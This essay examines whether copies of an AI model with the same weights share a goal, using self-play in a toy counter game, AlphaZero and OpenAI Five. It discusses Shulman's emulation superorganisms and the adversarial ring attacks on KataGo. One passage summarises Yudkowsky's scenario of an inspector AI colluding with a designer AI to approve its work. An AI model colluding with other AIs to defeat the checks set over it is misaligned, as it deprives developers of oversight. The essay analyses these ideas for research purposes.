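# Competitive self-play and the claim that AI copies with the same weights share a goal

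## Self-play, zero-sum rewards and the claim that copies share a goal

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself, and a learning procedure adjusts it according to the results. DeepMind used self-play to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, and OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five on the team video game Dota 2. When either program played against its current version, both sides used the same weights, the numbers learned in training, but they could not both win.

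In competitive self-play, two copies of the same model play to beat each other. This looks like a clear exception to the natural expectation that many copies of an AI model running at once would share a goal because they are the same model. Several writers on AI risk have expected roughly this. How much the exception proves depends on exactly what they expected and on what it means for a program to play to win.

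### A game with five counters

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of five. Whoever takes the last counter wins and scores +1, and the other player scores −1.

The game is small enough to solve by hand. A player who faces three counters loses against good play, because whether they take one or two, the opponent can take the rest. So a good player tries to leave three. With five counters, the first player can force a win by taking two.

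A program can learn this without anyone telling it. The simplest such program consists of four numbers, one for each heap size that gives the player a choice (five, four, three and two counters). Each number sets the probability of taking one counter rather than two, and when all four are zero, each move has a 50% chance. These numbers are the program's weights, also called parameters. A neural network has far more weights, up to billions, and combines them through long chains of arithmetic, but they also determine the output for each input.

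The weights compute a policy, a function that takes what a player observes and returns a probability for each possible action. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) defines it similarly, as a map from the stage of the game and the player's position to probability distributions over actions.

A copy is one running instance of a program. If two people load the same four numbers onto two laptops, there are two copies with identical weights. A role is a copy's position in the game, here first mover or second mover.

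One set of weights can play both sides because the program runs afresh on every turn, and its input is the game as it stands for the player about to move. At the start the input is "five counters" and the output might be "take two". The same four numbers then run on "three counters" to produce the second player's move. Only the state of the table has to pass between the two runs. In a card game, each run would receive only the cards in that player's hand, so one copy could have information that the other lacked, even though their weights are identical.

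### Rewards and returns

A reward is a number that the training set-up assigns to a player's situation after an action. In the counter game, every reward is zero until the last counter is gone. The return is a player's total reward over one game, so here it is +1 or −1.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard aim of this kind of training as choosing the policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

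$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ the starting state, and $R(s_t, a_t)$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all possible random outcomes.

The formula has one agent and one reward function. A two-player game has two rewards, so DiGiovanni and Zell write $R^i_t$ for the reward of player $i$ at time $t$, and note that it often also depends on the other players' actions. The index $i$ identifies a position in the game, not a set of weights. If identical copies play both positions, there are still two returns, $G_1$ for the first mover and $G_2$ for the second.

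In a zero-sum game, the two players' returns always add up to zero ($G_1 + G_2 = 0$), so one player's gain is the other's loss and no outcome is better for both. This holds even when the rules treat the players alike. DiGiovanni and Zell call a game symmetric when swapping the players swaps their rewards. The counter game is not symmetric because the first mover can force a win, but tossing a coin to decide who starts would make it symmetric. The players would then have the same rules and the same chance of winning, but every game would still have a loser.

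### How the program learns to beat itself

All four weights start at zero, and the program plays both seats. After each game, the learning procedure makes the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's moves slightly less probable. Early on, the program plays at random in both seats, and we can easily calculate each choice's average return to the player who makes it by working backward from the end of the game.

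| Counters left | Average return from taking one | Average return from taking two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |

Even against an opponent that chooses its moves by tossing a coin, the player gets a higher average return by taking two counters from five, one from four and two from two. These are also the winning moves in the solved game. The weights drift towards these moves, and the opponent improves too because it uses the same four weights. At three counters, the player's average return falls towards −1 whichever move it chooses, and the average return for leaving an opponent there rises towards +1.

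After enough games, the first mover wins nearly every time. If a person forces the first mover to blunder by taking only one counter, the second mover takes one of the remaining four, leaves three, and wins. Both players have the same weights, so the second mover has beaten a copy of itself that would almost always have won without the forced move.

### Self-play before AlphaZero

Self-play is older than the large neural networks that made it famous. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that improved by playing against a second version of itself. One version adjusted the coefficients of its position-scoring formula as it played, while the other kept its own fixed. When the adjusting version won, the fixed one took over its coefficients. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained TD-Gammon, a neural network that picked the moves for both sides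 of a backgammon board and learned from the results. It played nearly as well as the best human players. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves, trained only on games against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

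Some of these programs are better examples of copies in conflict than others. Samuel's two versions had different coefficients for most of their play, so they were similar but not identical. In TD-Gammon, a single network chose the moves for both sides. The term "self-play" covers both arrangements, and DiGiovanni and Zell use it more broadly still, to mean running a learning algorithm against copies of itself, which may each keep their own estimates and diverge as they learn. Only games in which both sides run on the same weights at the same moment can test a claim about identical weights.

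### What people have claimed about copies

The claim that copies share a goal has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that identical weights are enough, in every case, to give copies a common goal. The weak version is that copies with identical weights are more likely to share a goal, or at least to cooperate, than systems with different weights in similar circumstances.

The argument is that a trained model's weights encode whatever it is disposed to pursue, so copying the weights copies the disposition. The exception is a goal that refers to whoever has it. If someone who wants to be rich is duplicated, the two people will each want to be rich themselves, and they may well fight over the bank account.

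The fullest early treatment of shared goals among copies is about emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that a saved emulation would have "motives, loyalties, and dispositions which would be initially shared by any copies". An owner could test the saved version exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting the software, and then run any number of copies with known loyalties. The copies could staff an army or a police force and solve collective problems without a legal system to enforce cooperation.

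The rest of the paper shows that the quoted phrase does not make the strong claim, although it seems to when read alone. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he contrasts it with emulations that are "self-concerned". In one of his examples, an owner copies a worker at her peak, has the copy work for an hour, then deletes it and replaces it with a fresh one. Members of a superorganism accept this, but self-concerned copies would rather escape. In another example, either of two rival powers could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Self-concerned emulations would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would treat the losses as ordinary turnover. Both populations may consist of perfect copies, and they differ in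 what the original cared about.

Shulman describes how a shared aim can fail to survive copying. In his example, an emulation, A, cares only about her own future selves, meaning the copies that descend from her. She creates B and C and cares about them equally. A would benefit if B and C cared about each other, but Shulman does not assume that they will, because B cares about B's own descendants and C is not one of them. A would therefore want to use psychological methods to change B and C, which would be unnecessary if copying alone made them care about each other. Shulman also allows that copies may come to value different things as their experiences differ, and he proposes deleting each copy after a limited time, before its values change. This is a version of the weak claim that relies on psychological modification and scheduled deletion to keep the copies' goals aligned.

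Shulman later extended the argument from emulations to software in general. The abstract of his seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* describes copied programs "subsequently diverging", and pressures that favour the emergence of superorganisms among them. Those pressures would be unnecessary if copying alone produced a superorganism. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson restates part of the case as the claims that shared values make coordination easier and that building them in costs little. On that account, someone has to build the shared values in.

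The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) often comes up here because it lists advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. A reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, includes among them that such minds "could have well aligned goals as a result of this duplication". The summariser's word "could" allows for many cases in which duplication doesn't produce aligned goals, so the sentence supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

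Item 35 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, is about playing AIs off against each other, for instance by having one check another's work. It claims that "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of making as many staples as possible, while another inspects the designs and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves its designs. The inspector can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, so it approves them. This is collusion, meaning cooperation between systems that their developers had set up as opponents or as checks on each other.

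The example doesn't depend on identical weights or a common objective. One party still wants staples and the other paperclips, and they have struck a bargain. Item 34 also explicitly assumes different goals, with twenty superintelligences that have "different utility functions" and cooperate with each other but not with humanity. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), which is partly a reply to these two items, also takes them to be about "many co-equal AGI's with different goals". Identical copies might find verification easier, since each already runs the code it needs to reason about, but item 35 doesn't make this argument or depend on it. Yudkowsky also limits the mechanism to minds well above human level.

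None of these authors clearly makes the strong claim. It is still worth testing, because it is what remains of their views without the qualifications, and a short phrase such as "they're all the same model" leaves out every qualification.

### The counterexample as an argument

Set out in steps, the case against the strong claim runs as follows.

1. The two players have identical weights.
2. Each plays to make the other lose.
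3. Players with a common objective would not do so.
4. So identical weights are not enough for a common objective.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, so any dispute has to be about the premises. One real counterexample is sufficient, because the claim that having the same weights is "enough" for copies to share a goal allows no exceptions. The counter game would work as well as AlphaZero.

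Step 1 is documented fact whenever a network plays its current self, but it fails when the opponent is an earlier version. The copies receive different inputs, but so would any two copies doing different jobs in the world, so a strong claim that covered only copies with identical inputs would apply to almost nothing.

Step 2 is open to more doubt. One objection is that four numbers that determine how many counters to take have no objective, and "plays to make the other lose" only describes moves that happen to have that effect. This objection matters a great deal in some settings, but it does not help the strong claim here. If the copies have no objectives, they have identical weights and no common objective, so the claim is false of them. A defender can retreat to saying that identical weights suffice for a common objective among copies that have objectives. But that requires an account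 of what having an objective consists in, and the account must include a future AI model while excluding a chess network that reliably finds checkmate.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is false as a general statement about players. Two friends who practise chess together share the aim of improving, and each tries hard to win because an opponent who throws games is no use to either of them. In self-play, improvement is the engineers' aim, and it isn't needed to explain any move the copies make. After training, someone can freeze the weights so that nothing either copy does will improve the network, and the copies will go on beating each other exactly as before. This is a problem for the suggestion that the copies are like the two friends.

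The counter game also shows how copies with a common objective would play. If both copies wanted the first mover to win, then after the first mover's blunder leaves four counters, the second mover should take two so that the first mover can take the last two. The trained policy instead takes one and wins as the second mover. If both copies cared about the total of their two returns, neither would have a reason to prefer one move to another, because that total is always zero, but the trained policy clearly prefers some moves to others.

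A subtler reply to step 3, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that both copies may have the same objective, which is that the player in this seat should win. The wording of the objective and the weights that encode it are identical for both copies, and only the seat differs. This is right in one sense of "the same goal", and in that sense self-play does not refute the strong claim. But the claim then no longer supports the prediction that made it interesting, which was that copies would work together. Two candidates for one post also have the same goal in this sense, and that gives us no reason to expect them to collude.

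Self-play is much weaker evidence against the weak claim. Copies could oppose each other in one case and still cooperate more often than strangers do. The case is also a poor sample, because designers chose these games precisely so that only one side could win. Two networks trained separately by different laboratories would also play to beat each other at the counter game. Copies and strangers behave alike there because two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, whatever their weights.

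Researchers who study self-play do not assume that copies will play well together, even when they could gain by it. DiGiovanni and Zell treat good joint play among copies as a property that an algorithm may have or lack, and they warn that copies may lose a considerable amount while they are still settling on a joint strategy. One algorithm in their survey has its copies play a fixed sequence of moves early on as a signal, so that each can recognize that it is facing a copy.

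## AlphaZero: one network choosing the moves of both sides

AlphaZero used separate networks for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the method and reported the first matches. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported longer matches in *Science*. The training works much like training on the counter game, except that the program searches ahead before every move.

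### One move in a training game

When White is to move in a chess game, the program first turns the position into an input for the network, a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board. Six grids mark the pieces of the player to move, one for each type, and six more mark the opponent's pieces. The stack includes these twelve grids for each of the last eight positions, plus a few others for information such as castling rights and the colour of the player to move. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues write that the board "is oriented to the perspective of the current player". A white pawn therefore appears among the player's own pawns on White's turn and among the opponent's pawns on Black's.

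The network's input includes the player's role but does not identify the opponent, so the network receives the same kind of input whether it faces a copy of itself, a different program or a person.

From this input the network computes two outputs, written as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, $v$, is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

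AlphaZero doesn't play directly from $\mathbf{p}$. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations from the current position, 800 of them per move during training. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search carries the value back up the line to the start. AlphaZero took most of this procedure from its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe in detail. At each position along the line, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

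$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value the search has found so far for the move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. The first part favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. After the last continuation, the program converts the counts for the available moves into a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and draws its move from that list.

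On Black's turn, the program encodes the new position from Black's side and repeats the same steps with the same weights. AlphaGo Zero also keeps the part of the search tree below the move just played, so in a training game Black's search starts with calculations left over from White's. Although the two copies share weights and some calculations, they choose moves against each other.

### What the network learns from a game

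When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules to get the outcome $z$. Each position becomes a training example made up of the position itself, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the outcome $z$. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

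The first term is the squared gap between the actual outcome and the network's estimate of it.

The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. If the search gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the network gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, this term would be about 0.99. It would fall to about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. Minimizing this term trains the network to immediately propose moves it previously needed a search to find.

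The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant $c$, and does not depend on who won. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorizing its training games.

The second term doesn't depend on who won either. Unlike the counter-game program, AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the search on both players' turns, including the loser's. The result of the game changes the value estimates, which guide later searches. The players are opponents because each search looks for a good outcome for whoever is about to move.

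### How the sign changes between the players

The training procedure has to record each result from both players' perspectives. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues define the target at step $t$ as $z_t = \pm r_T$, where $r_T$ is the final reward and the sign depends on which player is to move. AlphaZero uses the same training procedure apart from the differences specified in its preprint, and it adds a target value of 0 for draws.

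Suppose Black wins a game. The table below takes four positions from it, with invented figures for the network's estimates.

| Player to move | Network's estimate $v$ | Target $z$ | Squared error $(z-v)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +0.1 | −1 | 1.21 |
| Black | 0.0 | +1 | 1.00 |
| White | −0.4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| Black | +0.7 | +1 | 0.09 |

Training pushes the estimate towards −1 in both positions where White is to move and towards +1 in both where Black is. All four adjustments change the same weights, but they don't simply cancel, because the network receives a different input each time.

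The sign also changes within the search. Suppose Black is choosing between two moves, A and B. After A, it is White's turn, and the network estimates the position at −0.2 for White. A position that is slightly bad for White is slightly good for Black, so the search reverses the sign and gives A a value of +0.2. After B, the estimate for White is +0.5, so B gets −0.5 and A has the higher value for Black.

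The search then looks one move deeper and finds a reply to A that leaves Black in a position worth −0.8 to Black. That position is worth +0.8 to White, so the search will tend to choose this reply for White in later continuations. The average for A drops to −0.3, the mean of +0.2 and −0.8, and keeps dropping as the search returns to the reply. Unless the search finds something better for Black after A, B soon overtakes A.

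*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an equivalent method, in which every value is recorded from the perspective of the player choosing the actual move. The search then favours high values on that player's turns and low values on the opponent's. In code that davidADSP (2019) posted for this type of search, a single line adds the value at positions where the same player is to move and subtracts it at the others.

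Black's search therefore predicts White's replies with the same weights that White will use to choose them. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a sensible way to model an opponent in self-play, because the opponent is running the same network. Identical weights make each copy unusually good at predicting the other, and the search uses those predictions to find moves that leave the other copy worse off.

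### Scale and results

The preprint and the *Science* paper give the same figures for most of the training but describe different matches against Stockfish, the chess program that won a leading computer championship in 2016. The processors in the table are TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
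| Processors generating games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Processors training the network | 64 | 16 |
| Training time for chess | 9 hours | about 9 hours |
| Match with Stockfish | 100 games, one minute per move | 1,000 games, three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's results | 28 won, 72 drawn, none lost | 155 won, 839 drawn, 6 lost |

According to the preprint, the chess network trained on 44 million games against itself. Both papers report that after four hours of training, or about 300,000 steps, it overtook Stockfish in test games played at one second per move.

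In AlphaGo Zero, after every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 test games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then played both sides of the next batch of training games, so the two players were identical, as in AlphaZero, but they could be older than the network learning from their games. Different weights played each other only in the test games. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights. Silver and colleagues report in the *Science* paper that it still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

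### Do the copies really try to beat each other?

The case against the strong claim assumes that each copy plays to make the other lose. The training rule is designed to produce such play, but it could fail to do so. Perhaps the copies settle into a way of playing in which neither presses the other very hard.

AlphaZero's results against other programs are good evidence that its copies don't hold back against each other. Every opponent in its training was a copy of itself, and its input doesn't identify the opponent. If the network had learned to play weaker moves against copies, it would have had no obvious way to stop doing so against Stockfish. The moves leading up to a position might reveal the opponent, but nothing in training rewarded the network for using that information. So the copies very probably use the same policy against each other that beat Stockfish, and play just as hard,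 whether or not AlphaZero has goals in any fuller sense.

The many chess draws in the table came from games against Stockfish, a different program, so they are not evidence that AlphaZero cooperates with a copy of itself. Chess players have also long believed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so draws can be common even when neither side is cooperating.

### The attacks on KataGo

A more serious challenge comes from research on KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no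 access to the weights.

The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this attack by changing KataGo's rules for passing, then trained another adversary, which found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

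The adversary was weak at Go but beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness in its play. Human amateurs did not share that weakness and beat the adversary easily. The method was simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

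| Source | Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | No defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Tseng and colleagues | Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Tseng and colleagues | Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
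| Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The figure for 10 million positions comes from only 50 games, but even a much lower rate would be remarkable against a program searching that deeply. All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, but won less often against deeper searches.

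### Why neither copy used the weakness

KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without either side learning to exploit the ring. There are several reasons to think that the copies had never found the attack, though someone who knew only their record in self-play might suspect that they were sparing each other.

Restraint means passing up a move that one rates as the best available, and KataGo's estimates show that it did not rate the attack highly. In the games it lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A copy playing the attacker's side would have the same weights, so it would tend to make the same mistake in reverse and rate the attack as losing.

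Random exploration was unlikely to correct this. Programs of this type add noise to the network's move probabilities during training so that they sometimes try unusual moves. But Silver and colleagues note of AlphaGo Zero that the search can still overrule moves it rates as bad. The ring attack takes many moves to set up and brings no gain until the end. A copy that began one by chance would probably abandon it, because the search would rate each further step as a mistake.

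The developer's first defence is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the copies were sparing each other. It changed where some games started but kept the aim of winning. If the copies had been sparing each other, they could have continued from the new positions, and the defending side would have learned that its rings were safe. Instead KataGo learned to resist the original adversary, whose worst result was no wins in 50 games against one of the newer networks. When games started in the middle of an attack, the copies evidently played it out and learned from it. Retrained adversaries could still win with variations on the same idea, but this was a failure to generalize rather than a sign that the copies were holding back.

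Wang and colleagues believe that no human had exploited the weakness before their work either, although Go players had practiced against KataGo since 2019 and had good reason to want to beat it.

Identical weights may still be part of the explanation. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional network as the cause and name self-play as a likely remaining one. They suggest that playing only an opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" may discourage exploration, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, copies are bad at finding each other's mistakes because they make the same ones. Programs with different weights can also share a weakness. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs trained by self-play.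 Those rates are low, but the adversary was predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, and human players have since beaten both programs with the ring attack.

The attacks rule out reading the premise to mean that a copy trained by self-play finds the most damaging reply to its twin. In some positions it does not even come close. It plays the move that its own search rates best for its own side, which is enough for the case against the strong claim.

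## OpenAI Five: the same weights as teammates and as opponents

AlphaZero's copies play only as opponents. Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, and in most of OpenAI Five's training games one network played all ten positions, so each copy had four allies and five enemies with the same weights. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which OpenAI trained from June 2018 to April 2019.

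### Ten copies in one match

Each player controls one character, called a hero. The teams' bases are in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Heroes fight each other and the computer-controlled soldiers that both bases send out, earning gold and experience that make them stronger. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

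OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million weights and picks an action 7.5 times a second. A separate copy controls each hero and has its own memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. The copies on a team receive almost the same input, about 16,000 numbers describing what their team can see. Part of the input identifies which hero the copy controls, because otherwise the copies would tend to choose the same actions. The input also marks whether each visible unit is on the copy's own team.

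Teammates also exchange a little information inside the network. For a quarter of the numbers that enter its memory step, each copy receives the highest value among the team's five copies. Berner and colleagues added this so that a copy could respond to the few inputs that only its teammates receive. Copies on opposing teams have no such link. The version that OpenAI (2018) described in a June post had no explicit communication channel, even between teammates.

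### Which games the network learns from

In 80% of training games, the latest weights play against themselves, so all ten players are identical copies. In the other 20%, they play against an older version, which helps keep the network from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer meets.

As in the counter game, the learning procedure makes actions more or less probable according to the rewards that follow. Berner and colleagues don't say whether it learns from both teams or only one. In games against older versions, it very probably learns only from the current team, because the researchers found that training slows down considerably when the data comes from weights even a few minutes out of date. In games between identical teams, it could learn from either team's play or both.

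The comparison between allies and enemies holds either way. Each copy's inputs describe the game relative to its own team, and its rewards depend on what happens to that team. What the network learns from playing on one side therefore carries over to the other, much as AlphaZero's network uses the same weights for White and Black.

### Results against people

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The match used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once.

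OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Berner and colleagues note that the wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, sometimes before the match had properly begun. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%.

As with AlphaZero, strong play against outsiders makes it unlikely that the copies had learned to go easy on each other. The listed inputs don't include who controls the enemy heroes, so a habit of going easy on copies would probably have carried over to other opponents.

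Identical copies can be very unequal opponents. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports tests of a network on another ten-hero game, whose two sides are called radiant and dire. When the network played against itself, the radiant copies won all 300 games. The dire copies don't seem to have given up, since they lasted about twice as long as a player choosing random moves on that side.

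### How the rewards divide the ten copies

If the only reward came at the end of a 45-minute match, it would be hard to tell which of thousands of actions had mattered. OpenAI therefore also rewarded events that usually help a team win. Some rewards go to a single hero, who gets 0.006 for each unit of gold and loses 1 for dying. Others go to everyone on the team, including 5 for winning the match. Hero $i$'s raw reward, written $\rho_i$, is the sum of its individual and team rewards.

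OpenAI then adjusted the raw rewards in two ways. One adjustment mixes each hero's reward with the team's average, $\bar{\rho}$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

The number $\tau$, which OpenAI called team spirit, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 each hero keeps its own raw reward, and at 1 all five receive the team's average reward.

The other adjustment subtracts the enemy team's average raw reward, $\bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}$, from every hero's reward. Together they give

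$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho} - \bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}$$

Suppose one hero earns 1, one enemy hero loses 1, and the other eight heroes get nothing. The first hero's team averages 0.2 and the enemy team averages −0.2. Subtracting the enemy team's average adds 0.2 to the reward of each hero on the first team.

| | Raw reward | Final reward, τ = 0 | Final reward, τ = 0.5 | Final reward, τ = 1 |
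|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero who earns 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each of the hero's four teammates | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Enemy who loses 1 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Each of that enemy's four teammates | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Total for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Team spirit changes how a team's reward is divided among its members but not the team's total, which is 2 for the first team and −2 for the second in every column. Each total is five times the difference between the two teams' averages, with opposite signs for the two teams, so the ten final rewards always add up to zero.

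The raw rewards do not have this property. Suppose instead that the teams avoid each other and each of the ten heroes collects gold worth a reward of 1. The raw rewards add up to 10, so a truce looks attractive. After the subtraction, every hero's reward is 0 at any value of team spirit.

The 2018 post says that OpenAI made the subtraction "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations", meaning outcomes in which both teams gain. The engineers evidently thought that opposing copies might learn to cooperate for mutual benefit if the rewards allowed it. That doesn't show that they expected shared weights to cause this, because two separately trained teams could also learn that fighting costs them gold. But we can't learn from OpenAI Five whether its copies would have settled into a truce, because the subtraction left them nothing to gain from one.

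### Allies and enemies compared

The copies on a team cooperate, at least in ways that help them win. As training went on, OpenAI Five began to concentrate gold on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, which leaves less for the other heroes. Blitz, a professional Dota commentator who played against the 2018 version, told OpenAI, "It feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy."

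Copies on the same team can also do different jobs for a common purpose, even though they have the same weights and almost the same input. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict, from a copy's memory, whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against OG, the predictions sometimes differed between heroes on the same team. In a few cases, the networks predicted that one or two heroes would stay out of an attack, and the recording of the match showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map.

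In a self-play match, five more copies are trying to kill these heroes and destroy their base. All ten copies have the same weights, but each cooperates with the four that are rewarded with it and fights the five that are rewarded in the opposite direction. This is a better counterexample to the strong claim than a two-player game, because it rules out the reply that the network is incapable of cooperating with a copy of itself.

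It is not a controlled experiment on rewards, though. Allies and enemies differ in other ways too:

- The input marks which units are on the copy's own team.
- Teammates see the same parts of the map and exchange some information inside the network, while enemies do neither.
- The rules of Dota 2 let only one team win, whatever rewards the engineers add.

OpenAI never ran a comparison in which the labels and rules stay the same but enemies are rewarded jointly, so we cannot measure how much of the difference in behaviour comes from the rewards alone. The labels seem unlikely to produce the difference by themselves, because an "enemy" label is just a number to an untrained network, which has to learn from rewards whether to attack units that carry it. The strong claim is that identical weights are enough for copies to share a goal whatever the labels, rules and rewards, so it fails whichever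 of these causes the difference.

OpenAI's matches with mixed teams are evidence against the idea that the copies help their teammates because they are copies. In its post on the April 2019 match, OpenAI reports that the system could play alongside human teammates, although copies of it had controlled every hero in training. Sheever, a Dota commentator, said of one computer-controlled teammate that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point." OpenAI called the ability "rudimentary", and players' impressions don't measure how well the mixed teams worked. Still, the network seems to have learned to help whoever was on its team, including humans, who share none of its weights.

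### Varying the team spirit

Team spirit is a cleaner test in one respect, because changing it alters how far teammates' rewards overlap without altering the labels or the rules of the game. Teammates have the same weights as each other at both τ = 0 and τ = 1, but at τ = 0 they are partly rivals. If two of them could each land the final blow on an enemy soldier, only the one who does so collects the extra reward, so each gains by getting there first. At τ = 1, they receive the same reward whoever lands it.

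OpenAI wanted the network to end up playing for the team, so it raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training. OpenAI started with a low value because when a hero shares its teammates' rewards, its reward is a noisier measure of whether its own actions were good. That makes the basics, such as how to fight, harder to learn.

Berner and colleagues tested this by training separate systems with different fixed values of team spirit and tracking their skill ratings. On their scale, random play scores 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins roughly 80% of games. A team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at first, up to a rating of about 125. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest.

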